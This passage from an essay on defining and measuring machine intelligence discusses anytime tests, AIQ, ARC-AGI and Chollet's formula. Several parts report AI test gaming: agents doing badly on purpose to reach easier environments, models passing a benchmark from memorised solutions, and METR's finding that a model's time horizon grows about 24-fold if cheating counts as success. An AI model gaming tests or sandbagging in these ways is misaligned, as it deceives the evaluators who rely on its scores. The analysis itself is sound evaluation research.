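The test starts with the simplest environment and gives the examinee a microsecond in it. The time grows by half with each new environment, so after 34 of them the examinee has about a second in the next, and the whole test has taken only about two. The complexity ξ changes with the average reward R in the environment just finished:

new ξ = ξ + ξR/2.

An agent that averages 0.4 at complexity 10 therefore moves up to 12, and one that averages −0.4 moves down to 8. The final score is the average of R over all the environments used. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe call this an anytime test because the examiner can stop at any moment and still have an estimate.

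Much of their paper deals with ways an agent could cheat. Since the score is an average, an agent could act at random until it happened to be ahead and then stop. To prevent this, they count fewer actions the longer the agent stays idle. If an agent takes ten actions in the first second of a ten-second session and then stops, only the first action counts.

An agent could also do badly on purpose to get back to easy environments. If a tiny loss were enough to send it back, it could alternate between rewards near 1 and just below 0 and average about 0.5. The formula instead requires a larger loss to reach an easier environment. After a reward of 1 raises the complexity by half, the agent has to lose two thirds of a point to return to where it was. It can still average about 0.17 this way until it runs out of unused easy environments, so the formula reduces the benefit of doing badly on purpose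 without removing it.

### Random programs as exam questions

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, built a simpler test, which they call the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient or AIQ. It generates a program at random, lets the agent interact with it as an environment for a fixed number of rounds, and records the reward. Short programs turn up more often, so nobody has to calculate any Kolmogorov complexities to weight the results. With N sampled programs, the score is simply

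AIQ = (reward in program 1 + … + reward in program N) / N.

The programs are written in BF, a language with only eight instructions. Any random string is a valid BF program once a few technicalities are settled. Legg and Veness discard any program that takes more than 1,000 steps in a round. About 90% of programs stay within this limit, but the limit excludes any environment that needs much computation.

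They run every program twice, the second time with rewards and punishments swapped, so that a random agent scores zero and the estimates are more precise. An agent that does nothing also scores zero, as it does on Alexander and Hutter's symmetric machines.

Legg and Veness expect the choice of reference machine to affect the results for limited agents, and say that a language like BF favours small abstract puzzles, rather like those in IQ tests. For agents meant to work in the real world, they would prefer a machine whose short programs resemble the real world, but that would be far harder to build. Anyone can rerun the AIQ test and get about the same score, but the score measures intelligence only if success in small BF programs does.

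### Twenty people against a table of numbers

If these tests work, people should do better on them than very simple learning programs. Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) checked this in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, using a simplified version of the anytime test that didn't adapt to the examinee.

Each environment had three to nine connected cells. Two characters, Good and Evil, moved between the cells in a repeating pattern, leaving rewards and punishments, and the examinee had to work out which character was which and where to go. Twenty students and staff from a university department saw the cells as coloured squares and the characters as meaningless symbols. They took 350 steps in seven environments, at an estimated four seconds a step.

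The people competed against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a table of the reward to expect from each action in each situation and corrects it a little after every step. Q-learning averaged 0.259 and the people averaged 0.237, a difference that was not statistically significant (P = 0.506). Rewards fell as environments became more complex, and this correlation was stronger for Q-learning (−0.44) than for people (−0.26).

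The comparison wasn't quite fair, because Insa-Cabrera and colleagues had chosen Q-learning's two settings by trying 400 combinations for 1,000 sessions each, in episodes of 10,000 steps. If each session was one episode, that is about four billion steps of practice, though only the two settings carried over into the test. The sample was also small. A calculation from their statistics suggests that people could really be ahead by about 0.05 on average, but probably not by much more.

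That would still be a tiny lead over a program that Insa-Cabrera and colleagues "do not consider … very intelligent". They conclude that the test was probably not general enough, and suspect that the distribution of environments is to blame. Simple patterns dominate it, and nothing in it rewards an examinee for building on earlier knowledge or dealing with other agents that respond to its actions. They want new distributions that give examinees more chance to show intelligence.

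Legg and Hutter had guessed that some learning algorithms might not be far behind people on their measure, so Insa-Cabrera and colleagues could have accepted the result as confirmation. They rejected the test instead, because they were less sure that the test was sound than that people are more intelligent than Q-learning. Rejecting it seems the right choice, but it means that they already had a concept of intelligence against which to check the test.

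### Leaked questions and disputed passes in 2026

Language models have made it much harder to enforce the old rule that test takers must not see the questions beforehand. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) describes two hypothetical AI agents, one of which has trained on material related to an IQ test. That agent may score higher even if the other is better in every other ability.

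Something like this happened to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems that developers used for years to compare models. A solution passes if it satisfies automatic checks. Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* and The Decoder both report that OpenAI published an audit in February 2026 and said the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. Leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and at least 59.4% of them had checks that rejected correct solutions.

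That is at least 82 problems, or about a sixth of the whole set. A model that solves one of them correctly in its own way may fail, while a model that remembers the published solution will pass. Among the highest-scoring models, a better score could therefore reflect better memory. A strict operationalist defines coding ability as whatever the benchmark measures, so they would have to call any solution that fails the checks a bad one, and couldn't describe this fault.

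The research organisation METR had a different problem, which was how to score cheating. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In its June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR gave a horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and over 270 hours if it counts as success. METR considered neither figure robust.

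The two figures differ by a factor of about 24, although they come from the same model and the same tasks. On Bridgman's theory they measure different abilities, because the marking rule is part of the operation. That is close to the truth here, since one figure measures the ability to do the work and the other measures the ability to pass by any means. Cheating like this isn't trivial in the way the Perl program is, because finding a flaw in a test may take ingenuity. But an employer who wants a week's work done needs the figure that measures the ability to do the work.

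### What a test needs before it can serve as a definition

The marking rule has to cover cheating before anyone takes the test, or the examiner chooses the score. The questions also have to be new to the examinee, so a fixed list can't define intelligence for long once its answers are public. The ARC benchmarks keep some of their problems private for this reason.

Examiners should also give the test to some trivial agents before they trust it, such as a random agent, one that does nothing, one that always repeats the same action, and a keyword-matching program of a few hundred lines. If any of them does well, the test has failed as a definition of intelligence, even if it works well on people. For each new kind of examinee, someone also has to show that high scores correlate with good performance on tasks outside the test.

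To keep producing new questions, an examiner must be able to describe what kind of questions belong on the test. That description largely serves as the definition of intelligence, and any particular exam only estimates how the examinee would do on all the questions the description covers. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe claim that a general and formal intelligence test provides a definition of intelligence. This is true of their own test, because it includes a mathematical procedure for generating environments and ranking them by complexity. But the procedure requires a reference machine, so their definition depends on the same arbitrary choice that was a problem for universal intelligence.

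Physicists faced a similar problem with temperature. Mercury and alcohol thermometers that are marked to agree at two temperatures disagree slightly in between. While temperature was defined as whatever a thermometer showed, nobody could say which one was wrong. That took a theory of heat that defined temperature independently of any particular liquid. Boring hoped that further observation would do something similar for intelligence. Until it does, we can check a test score more easily than we can interpret it.

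## Intelligence as adaptive behaviour in complex environments

Examiners who have to keep writing new questions need some idea of the ability they are testing. Many critics of formal definitions would say it is the ability to adapt. They propose that a system is intelligent to the degree that it changes its behaviour to reach its goals in environments that are varied, changing and not known beforehand.

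Legg and Hutter's collection contains several definitions like this. The psychologist Rudolf Pintner defined intelligence as the ability to adapt to "relatively new situations in life". The computer scientist David Fogel called any system intelligent if it adapts its behaviour to meet goals in a range of environments.

### Where the idea comes from

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued around 1990 that artificial intelligence researchers were wrong to start with human reasoning. Evolution took far longer to produce animals that could move about and stay alive than to get from those animals to human reasoning, so he thought the earlier abilities must be the hard part. His robots had layers of simple reactions, such as avoiding obstacles and wandering, which all ran at once and responded directly to the sensors, without a central model of the world. A robot like this could cross an office where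 people kept moving the chairs. But his early robots learned almost nothing, and coped because their builders had given them good reactions.

Randall Beer's 1990 book *Intelligence as Adaptive Behavior* describes a simulated cockroach that walked, followed walls and looked for food. Beer later treated an animal and its surroundings as two systems that constantly influence each other. In his account, behaviour is adaptive if it keeps the animal within the limits it can survive.

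The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed in 1996 that the function of cognition is to help an organism deal with a complex environment. He didn't offer this as a definition of intelligence, but it helps to explain when adaptation is useful, since a fixed response works well in an environment that never changes.

Pei Wang, who works on general-purpose reasoning systems, gives the strictest version of this view. He defines intelligence as the ability to adapt "with insufficient knowledge and resources". This means the system has limited hardware, must answer in time, and must accept tasks its designer didn't foresee. AIXI has unlimited time to compute, so it isn't intelligent by Wang's definition. Brooks's early robots aren't either, because they didn't learn.

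### Trying the old counterexamples

A program of a million random bits doesn't change its behaviour in response to success or failure, so it doesn't count as intelligent under this definition, however long it is.

The do-nothing agent is just as easy to exclude. It can earn the maximum reward in an environment that rewards staying still, but it does so without changing anything, and only success that comes from changing counts under the proposal. The agent is excluded whichever reference machine is used.

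The file compressor is a harder case. The best compressors learn as they work through a file, without being told beforehand what it contains. If we call a short output their goal, they do adapt to reach it. But they lack variety, because they have only one goal and their outputs never affect the input they receive next. The proposal therefore counts a file compressor as slightly intelligent, which seems about right.

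A giant lookup table is an even harder case for definitions based on behaviour. An agent that follows a table of AIXI's responses changes its behaviour after each success and failure exactly as AIXI would, so anyone who judges only by behaviour has to call it adaptive. Wang can exclude it, because no agent with limited resources could store the table.

### Thermostats, bacteria and natural selection

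A thermostat turns the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. It reaches its goal in all kinds of weather by changing what it does. The engineer James Albus, whom MIRI quotes, wanted a definition that covered everything from a thermostat to the most sophisticated computer possible, so he would have accepted one that gave a thermostat a low score.

How low depends on the words "not known beforehand". If an electrician connects the thermostat to a cooler by mistake, it will keep making a cold room colder for as long as the power lasts. A system that learned would detect that its action was having the wrong effect. The thermostat works only because its designer already knew what the switch would do.

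The bacterium *E. coli* does slightly better. It swims in straight runs, separated by tumbles that point it in a random new direction. It compares the concentration of food now with the concentration a few seconds ago, and delays the next tumble if the concentration has risen. This lets it find food in any direction without a map. But if a food it swims towards became poisonous, a single bacterium wouldn't learn to avoid it.

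If intelligence is adaptive behaviour in complex environments, a population of bacteria might count as intelligent, because it adapts by natural selection. Selection has produced eyes and wings, and it has fitted organisms to deserts, deep oceans and hospital wards without prior information about any of them. If adapting to varied and unknown environments is enough, natural selection seems more intelligent than any person.

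One can reply that selection has no goals. It makes wolves better at catching deer and deer better at escaping wolves, and it is hard to name an aim that both changes serve. One can also accept that selection is adaptive but point out how much experience it needs. For some antibiotics, roughly one cell in a hundred million has a mutation that makes it resistant, and selection isolates that mutation only by killing the other cells. A chemist might find a way round the drug after a few dozen experiments. If a definition counts how much experience a system needs, selection scores very low, but above zero.

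### An expert who has stopped learning

After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no new lasting memories. Two years later he scored 112 on a standard IQ test. He could hold a conversation and solve a problem put in front of him, but he would then forget both.

If adaptation means lasting change, Molaison had almost no intelligence left, which is absurd. A defender of the definition can reply that he still adapted from one minute to the next, and that this is enough. That is a good answer for Molaison, but it makes the definition much weaker, because a thermostat also responds to current conditions.

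Most of us would call a retired surgeon intelligent if they had learned nothing for twenty years but could still deal with a difficult operation. Under the adaptive proposal, the surgeon's skill is a product of earlier intelligence, and the surgeon is intelligent now only to the extent that new cases still lead to new behaviour. This departs from ordinary usage, but it may be useful to engineers, who care a great deal about whether a machine can go beyond what its makers put into it.

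### A rock with a goal

MIRI describes intelligence as an agent's power to optimise the world "according to its preferences". If we say a rock has the goal of staying where it is, it does extremely well by that standard, because it has stayed there in all weather for thousands of years.

The adaptive proposal excludes this rock because it never changes its behaviour. But we could credit a stream with the goal of reaching the sea. It flows round boulders, and if somebody dams it, the water rises until it can flow over or around the dam. Its course changes with the terrain in ways that bring it closer to its supposed goal.

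The psychologist William James discussed a case like this in 1890. Iron filings move towards a magnet as Romeo moves towards Juliet, but if a card covers the magnet, the filings just press against the card. If a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he will climb it or look for a way round, even if he has to move away from her first. A stream in a hollow doesn't flow uphill to reach a lower valley beyond. The ability to take a detour distinguishes Romeo from the stream, although requiring it would also exclude some simple animals.

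The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested a more general test, under which we are entitled to treat a system as having beliefs and goals if doing so helps us predict it. Listing 1,000 left-or-right choices that a rat makes in a hundred different mazes takes 1,000 bits. If the rat always takes the shortest route to some cheese, and we have maps of the mazes, "takes the shortest route to the cheese" might replace the list with about 100 bits. For the rock, "doesn't move" is already about as short as a description can be, and adding "because it wants to stay here" only makes it longer. This test uses compression to answer a question that critics of compression raised.

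The test also needs an observer, and two observers might attribute different goals to the same animal. Beer avoids this by defining the goal as staying within the bodily limits outside which the animal dies. This works for animals but not for a chess computer, which has no such limits.

The remaining option is for an examiner to set the goals, as Legg and Hutter do with rewards. In a footnote, MIRI similarly proposes a standard range of preferences and environments. A rock would fail such a test if asked to move, sort letters or find its way out of a maze. The test may underrate a cat that isn't interested in the reward, but the examiner can look for a better one. Letting the examiner set the goals seems the best of these options for measuring intelligence, though the measure depends on which goals the examiner chooses.

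### When an environment is complex

The proposal also refers to complex environments. If "complex" means having high Kolmogorov complexity, the most complex environment is pure noise. An agent can't adapt to noise because the past contains no information about what comes next.

Godfrey-Smith equates complexity with variety, the number of different conditions that an organism may meet. The value of flexibility depends on whether this variety matters to the organism and whether there are reliable signs of it. For example, some water fleas grow a kind of armour when they smell predators. Suppose predators are around in 60% of seasons and both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. A flea that always grows armour is right 60% of the time, so a flea that follows the smell does better if the smell is accurate 90% of the time, but worse if it is accurate only 55% of the time.

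One could therefore measure useful complexity by what an agent can gain by changing its behaviour:

useful complexity = (best expected reward for any policy) − (best expected reward for any fixed action).

Three games, each with two buttons, illustrate this. Each game lasts 1,000 rounds and gives a reward of up to 0.001 per round. In the first, pressing the "up" button always earns the reward. In the second, a new coin toss in every round determines which button earns it. In the third, a single coin toss at the start determines which button earns it for the whole game.

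| Game | Best fixed action | Best policy | Useful complexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Up" always pays | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| New toss every round | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One toss at the start | 0.5 | 0.9995 | 0.4995 |

Noise scores zero on this measure, as does an environment that never varies. In the third game, an agent that learns tries one button, switches if it gives no reward, and loses half a round's reward on average. The measure depends on the rewards, so we have to specify an agent's goals before we can say how complex an environment is for it.

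*The World Is Bigger!* (December 2025) develops a related idea, but applies it to the agent's own behaviour. It treats an agent as part of the world it acts in, like a pattern of cells in Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells turn on and off according to fixed rules. The world always has more room than the agent, so the agent may be unable to store a complete solution and has to keep adjusting. The paper then defines an agent's *interactivity*, where "behaviour" covers both what the agent observes and what it does:

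interactivity = K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour | past behaviour).

The second term is the length of the shortest program that produces the future behaviour from the past behaviour as input. The do-nothing agent in a constant world scores about zero because both terms are tiny. An agent that tosses a coin for each of its next million actions also scores about zero, because both terms are about a million bits. An agent scores high only if its future behaviour is complex but follows from its past behaviour.

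A machine that endlessly replays a recording of a million coin tosses also meets this description. Its next million actions have a complexity of about a million bits, but a short program can produce them from a record of its past behaviour. The machine scores about a million bits even though it adapts to nothing. The long random program is therefore a problem not only for definitions that rate a system by its own complexity, but also a counterexample to this one, if we read it as a definition of intelligence.

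In practice, *The World Is Bigger!* replaces Kolmogorov complexity with the errors of the agent's own predictor. Interactivity is then the amount by which continued learning reduces those errors. This change answers most of the objection, because the machine that replays a recording would score zero once its predictor had learned the recording. An agent that stops learning also scores zero, and the paper proves that stopping is never the best choice for an agent that seeks interactivity.

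In the experiment, agents observed only their own actions. A purely linear neural network sustained its interactivity by producing actions that followed a slowly changing wave, while a standard nonlinear network failed to sustain it. The wave is learnable and never quite settles, but producing it accomplishes nothing. *The World Is Bigger!* suggests, explicitly as speculation, that an agent able to sustain this much interactivity could also learn useful behaviour of the same complexity.

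### Chollet's definition

In 2019 the software engineer François Chollet gave the adaptive proposal an exact form. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it has had and how far it must go beyond that experience. In slightly simplified notation, his formula is

intelligence = average over tasks of [ w × θ × Σ p(C) × G / (P + E) ].

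Here θ is the skill level the task requires, and w is the value the examiner places on reaching it. C is a curriculum, a particular series of training experiences, and p(C) is its probability. The sum covers only the curricula that bring the system to the required level.

The other three quantities are fractions of the Kolmogorov complexity of the task's shortest adequate solution:

- P, for priors, is the share of the solution that the system already contains before training.
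- E, for experience, is the relevant information that the system receives in training, with each piece counted when it is new to the system.
- G, for generalisation difficulty, is the share of the solution that one still can't derive from the system's starting state and the shortest program that does perfectly in training.

Suppose the shortest solution to a task takes 1,000 bits, there is only one curriculum, and w and θ both equal 1. A good learner starts with 200 of those bits and learns the other 800 in training. A forgetful learner starts with the same 200 but needs much of the information repeated, so its experience comes to 2,300 bits. Programmers have given a third system 600 of the bits and a fourth all 1,000.

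| System | P | E | G | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good learner | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Forgetful learner | 0.2 | 2.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Partly programmed system | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Fully programmed system | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four end up equally skilled. The fully programmed system scores zero because it never had to go beyond what it already contained.

The do-nothing agent scores zero for the same reason. If a task's solution is to do nothing, the agent contained that solution from the start, so G is 0. The task adds nothing to the score, however much weight an examiner gives it. This is a better result than any choice of reference machine gave for universal intelligence.

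The expert who has stopped learning also scores zero, which is much harder to accept. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue about Chollet's work, doubts that our broad everyday notion of intelligence can be reduced to efficiency at acquiring skills, but accepts that such efficiency is one sign of intelligence. That seems fair, because Chollet's definition covers one important part of what people mean by the word but leaves out the ability to use skills one already has.

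The measure also fails to exclude a giant lookup table that copies a general learner. The table contains a response to every situation, but a short program can print it by running the learner on every possible history. Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long that program takes to run, so the table has hardly any more prior information than the learner about which task it will meet, and it gets nearly the same score.

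Chollet's definition, the most exact version of the adaptive proposal, is fully formal and relies on the same mathematics as the definitions that proposal was supposed to replace. It uses Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate it exactly and it needs a reference machine. It also needs a range of tasks, and Chollet would choose tasks that people can do.

### Solving puzzles by compression

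Chollet built a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, instead of trying to calculate his formula. The puzzles should be hard for a system without the ability the formula describes. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. In one puzzle, the rule shifts most of each object one square to the right.

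Chollet kept 200 of the 1,000 ARC puzzles secret. *First Steps of an Approach to the ARC Challenge* (2021) quotes his view at the time that no existing machine learning technique seemed able to approach the puzzles. It tries to solve them by looking for the description that compresses each puzzle most, in the hope that this would also help with general intelligence.

Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, took this idea much further with a system called CompressARC. Suppose a puzzle has three example pairs and one unanswered grid, and every grid is ten squares by ten with ten possible colours. Storing one grid square by square takes about 332 bits, so the seven known grids take about 2,325. A program that contains the rule needs to store only the four starting grids, which take about 1,329 bits, plus the rule itself. It can then work out the three known answers and the missing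 fourth without storing any more bits.

Searching through all programs for the shortest would take far too long, so CompressARC instead uses a small neural network that turns random numbers into a complete puzzle. It adjusts the network to reduce the number of bits needed to pick out suitable random numbers and to correct the network's mistakes on the known grids. Mistakes on the unknown grid aren't counted, so whatever the network puts there is its answer.

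CompressARC starts from scratch on every puzzle and sees no others. It solved 20% of the 400 public evaluation puzzles with only 76,000 parameters. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), each puzzle took about 20 minutes on a single gaming graphics card. An ordinary network that Liao and Gu trained under the same restrictions solved 0.75%.

This is hard to reconcile with a sharp contrast between compression and adaptation. CompressARC uses compression to work out an unfamiliar rule from a handful of examples, which is what the adaptive camp asks for. It differs from a file compressor mainly in what it compresses and in what people do with the result. People judge CompressARC by whether it filled in the missing grid correctly, not by the size of its output.

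But CompressARC has more built-in knowledge than its size suggests. Liao and Gu designed the network by hand to treat all colours, rotations and reflections alike, and included an operation that shifts things by one square. They also used the training puzzles to improve their design. All this counts as priors in Chollet's formula, so the designers deserve part of the credit for the network's success.

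The puzzles are also a less reliable sign of intelligence than Chollet hoped. Liao and Gu's comparison includes an untrained program that solves 40% of a private set of puzzles by searching through combinations of rules. A system based on a large language model had reached 87.5% by the end of 2024, though only after training on vast amounts of data.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-1 tests only half of the adaptive proposal, because the solver never has to seek out information. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 squares. The player has to discover what the controls do, which object they move and how to win. According to *Schema* (2026), it has 25 public games, 55 that the organisers use for evaluations and 55 reserved for a competition.

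The score depends on how many actions a player needs, compared with people who are also playing for the first time. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that exploring and carrying out a plan both use up actions, so the count covers both. For each completed level,

level score = (human actions / agent's actions)²,

up to a maximum of 115%. If the human figure is 20 actions, an agent that needs 40 gets 25% and one that needs 200 gets 1%. Later levels count for more. The do-nothing agent completes no levels and scores zero, and an agent that acts at random will rarely do much better.

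When the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation released the games in March 2026, the best score of any leading model was 0.50%. Because the formula squares the ratio, an agent could get that score by completing every level with about 14 times as many actions as a person. Some of the models' trouble was with memory. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 scored about three times as high when it kept its earlier reasoning and condensed long histories. With those settings, it completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

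OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% in September with the standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that connects a model to the games, and the standard one carries forward only the notes the model saves. With another harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests, Astra scored 99.9%. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

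An agent in Legg and Hutter's sense is whatever receives the observations and chooses the actions, and that includes the harness, the software around the model. Astra with a poor memory and Astra with a good one are therefore two agents, each with its own score. The better memory doesn't supply solutions, so using it isn't cheating, just as it wouldn't have been cheating for Molaison to use his memory if he had regained it. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) instead treats the second figure as a fact about the harness. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* adds that rival developers can't use that harness, which is a good reason not to compare their scores with 99.9%.

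ARC Prize also reports that Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and made up its own shorthand to track the state and plan its moves. So Astra did very well on a test of adaptation partly by finding short descriptions, much as an advocate of compression would expect.

By November, *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reported a score of 16.53 on the hidden competition games, where the agent has nine hours and no internet access, so it can't call a large model over the network. The games and conditions are different, so this score doesn't show that progress has reversed. But the comparison suggests that much of Astra's ability depends on resources that the score for actions doesn't count.

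Chollet's formula would count some of those resources, because it divides by everything relevant that a system knew beforehand, whereas the games count only the actions taken during play. ARC Prize tries to make up for this by designing games that require only basic knowledge everyone has, such as what an object is. That makes the comparison with people fairer, but nobody has calculated how much Astra's training had already taught it about games of this kind. The 99.9% is therefore strong evidence that Astra learns unfamiliar games in few moves, but much weaker evidence of how efficiently it acquired that ability.

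If intelligence were defined as success at ARC-AGI-3, Astra would now count as about as intelligent as a person, or more so. ARC Prize doesn't say this. Live Science reports its view that closed, deterministic puzzles don't capture the open-ended complexity of the real world. This is reasonable, because the games take place in small worlds where nothing happens by chance, but it means that ARC Prize regards them as only a sample from a wider range of environments.

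### Whether this is Legg and Hutter's definition again

A supporter of universal intelligence can reply that none of this is new. Legg and Hutter say that the ability to learn and adapt is implicit in their informal definition, because an agent needs it to succeed in a wide range of environments. Fogel's definition is worded almost the same way as theirs. The two camps would then disagree only about which environments to include and how to weight them, a choice they have to make because of the "no free lunch" theorem.

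The reply is largely right about Fogel's version, and we can write the adaptive proposal as a change to Legg and Hutter's formula. Instead of adding up an agent's reward in each environment, we could add up its gain over the best fixed action there. The do-nothing agent could then never score above zero. But if the reference machine gave nearly all the weight to an environment that rewards doing nothing, every more active agent would score below zero, and the do-nothing agent would still come first.

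To prevent that, we would have to leave out environments in which an agent doesn't benefit from changing its behaviour. This would exclude the environment that rewards an agent for staying still and the trap that punishes any departure from doing nothing, but it would keep an environment that rewards an agent for looking at one signal, acting once if the signal is red, and then doing nothing forever. Changing behaviour helps slightly there, and someone could choose a reference machine that gives that environment a heavy weight. The adaptive proposal therefore needs a sensible choice of environments just as much as universal intelligence does.

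The reply is wrong about Wang and Chollet, who would still disagree with Legg and Hutter even if everyone agreed on the environments. Suppose two agents earn the same reward in all of them, one because its designers supplied the answers and the other because it worked them out. Legg and Hutter give both the same score. For Chollet, only the second has shown any intelligence, and Wang would also ask whether it worked out the answers with limited time and memory. An employer has reason to prefer the second agent only if they expect the work to go beyond those environments.
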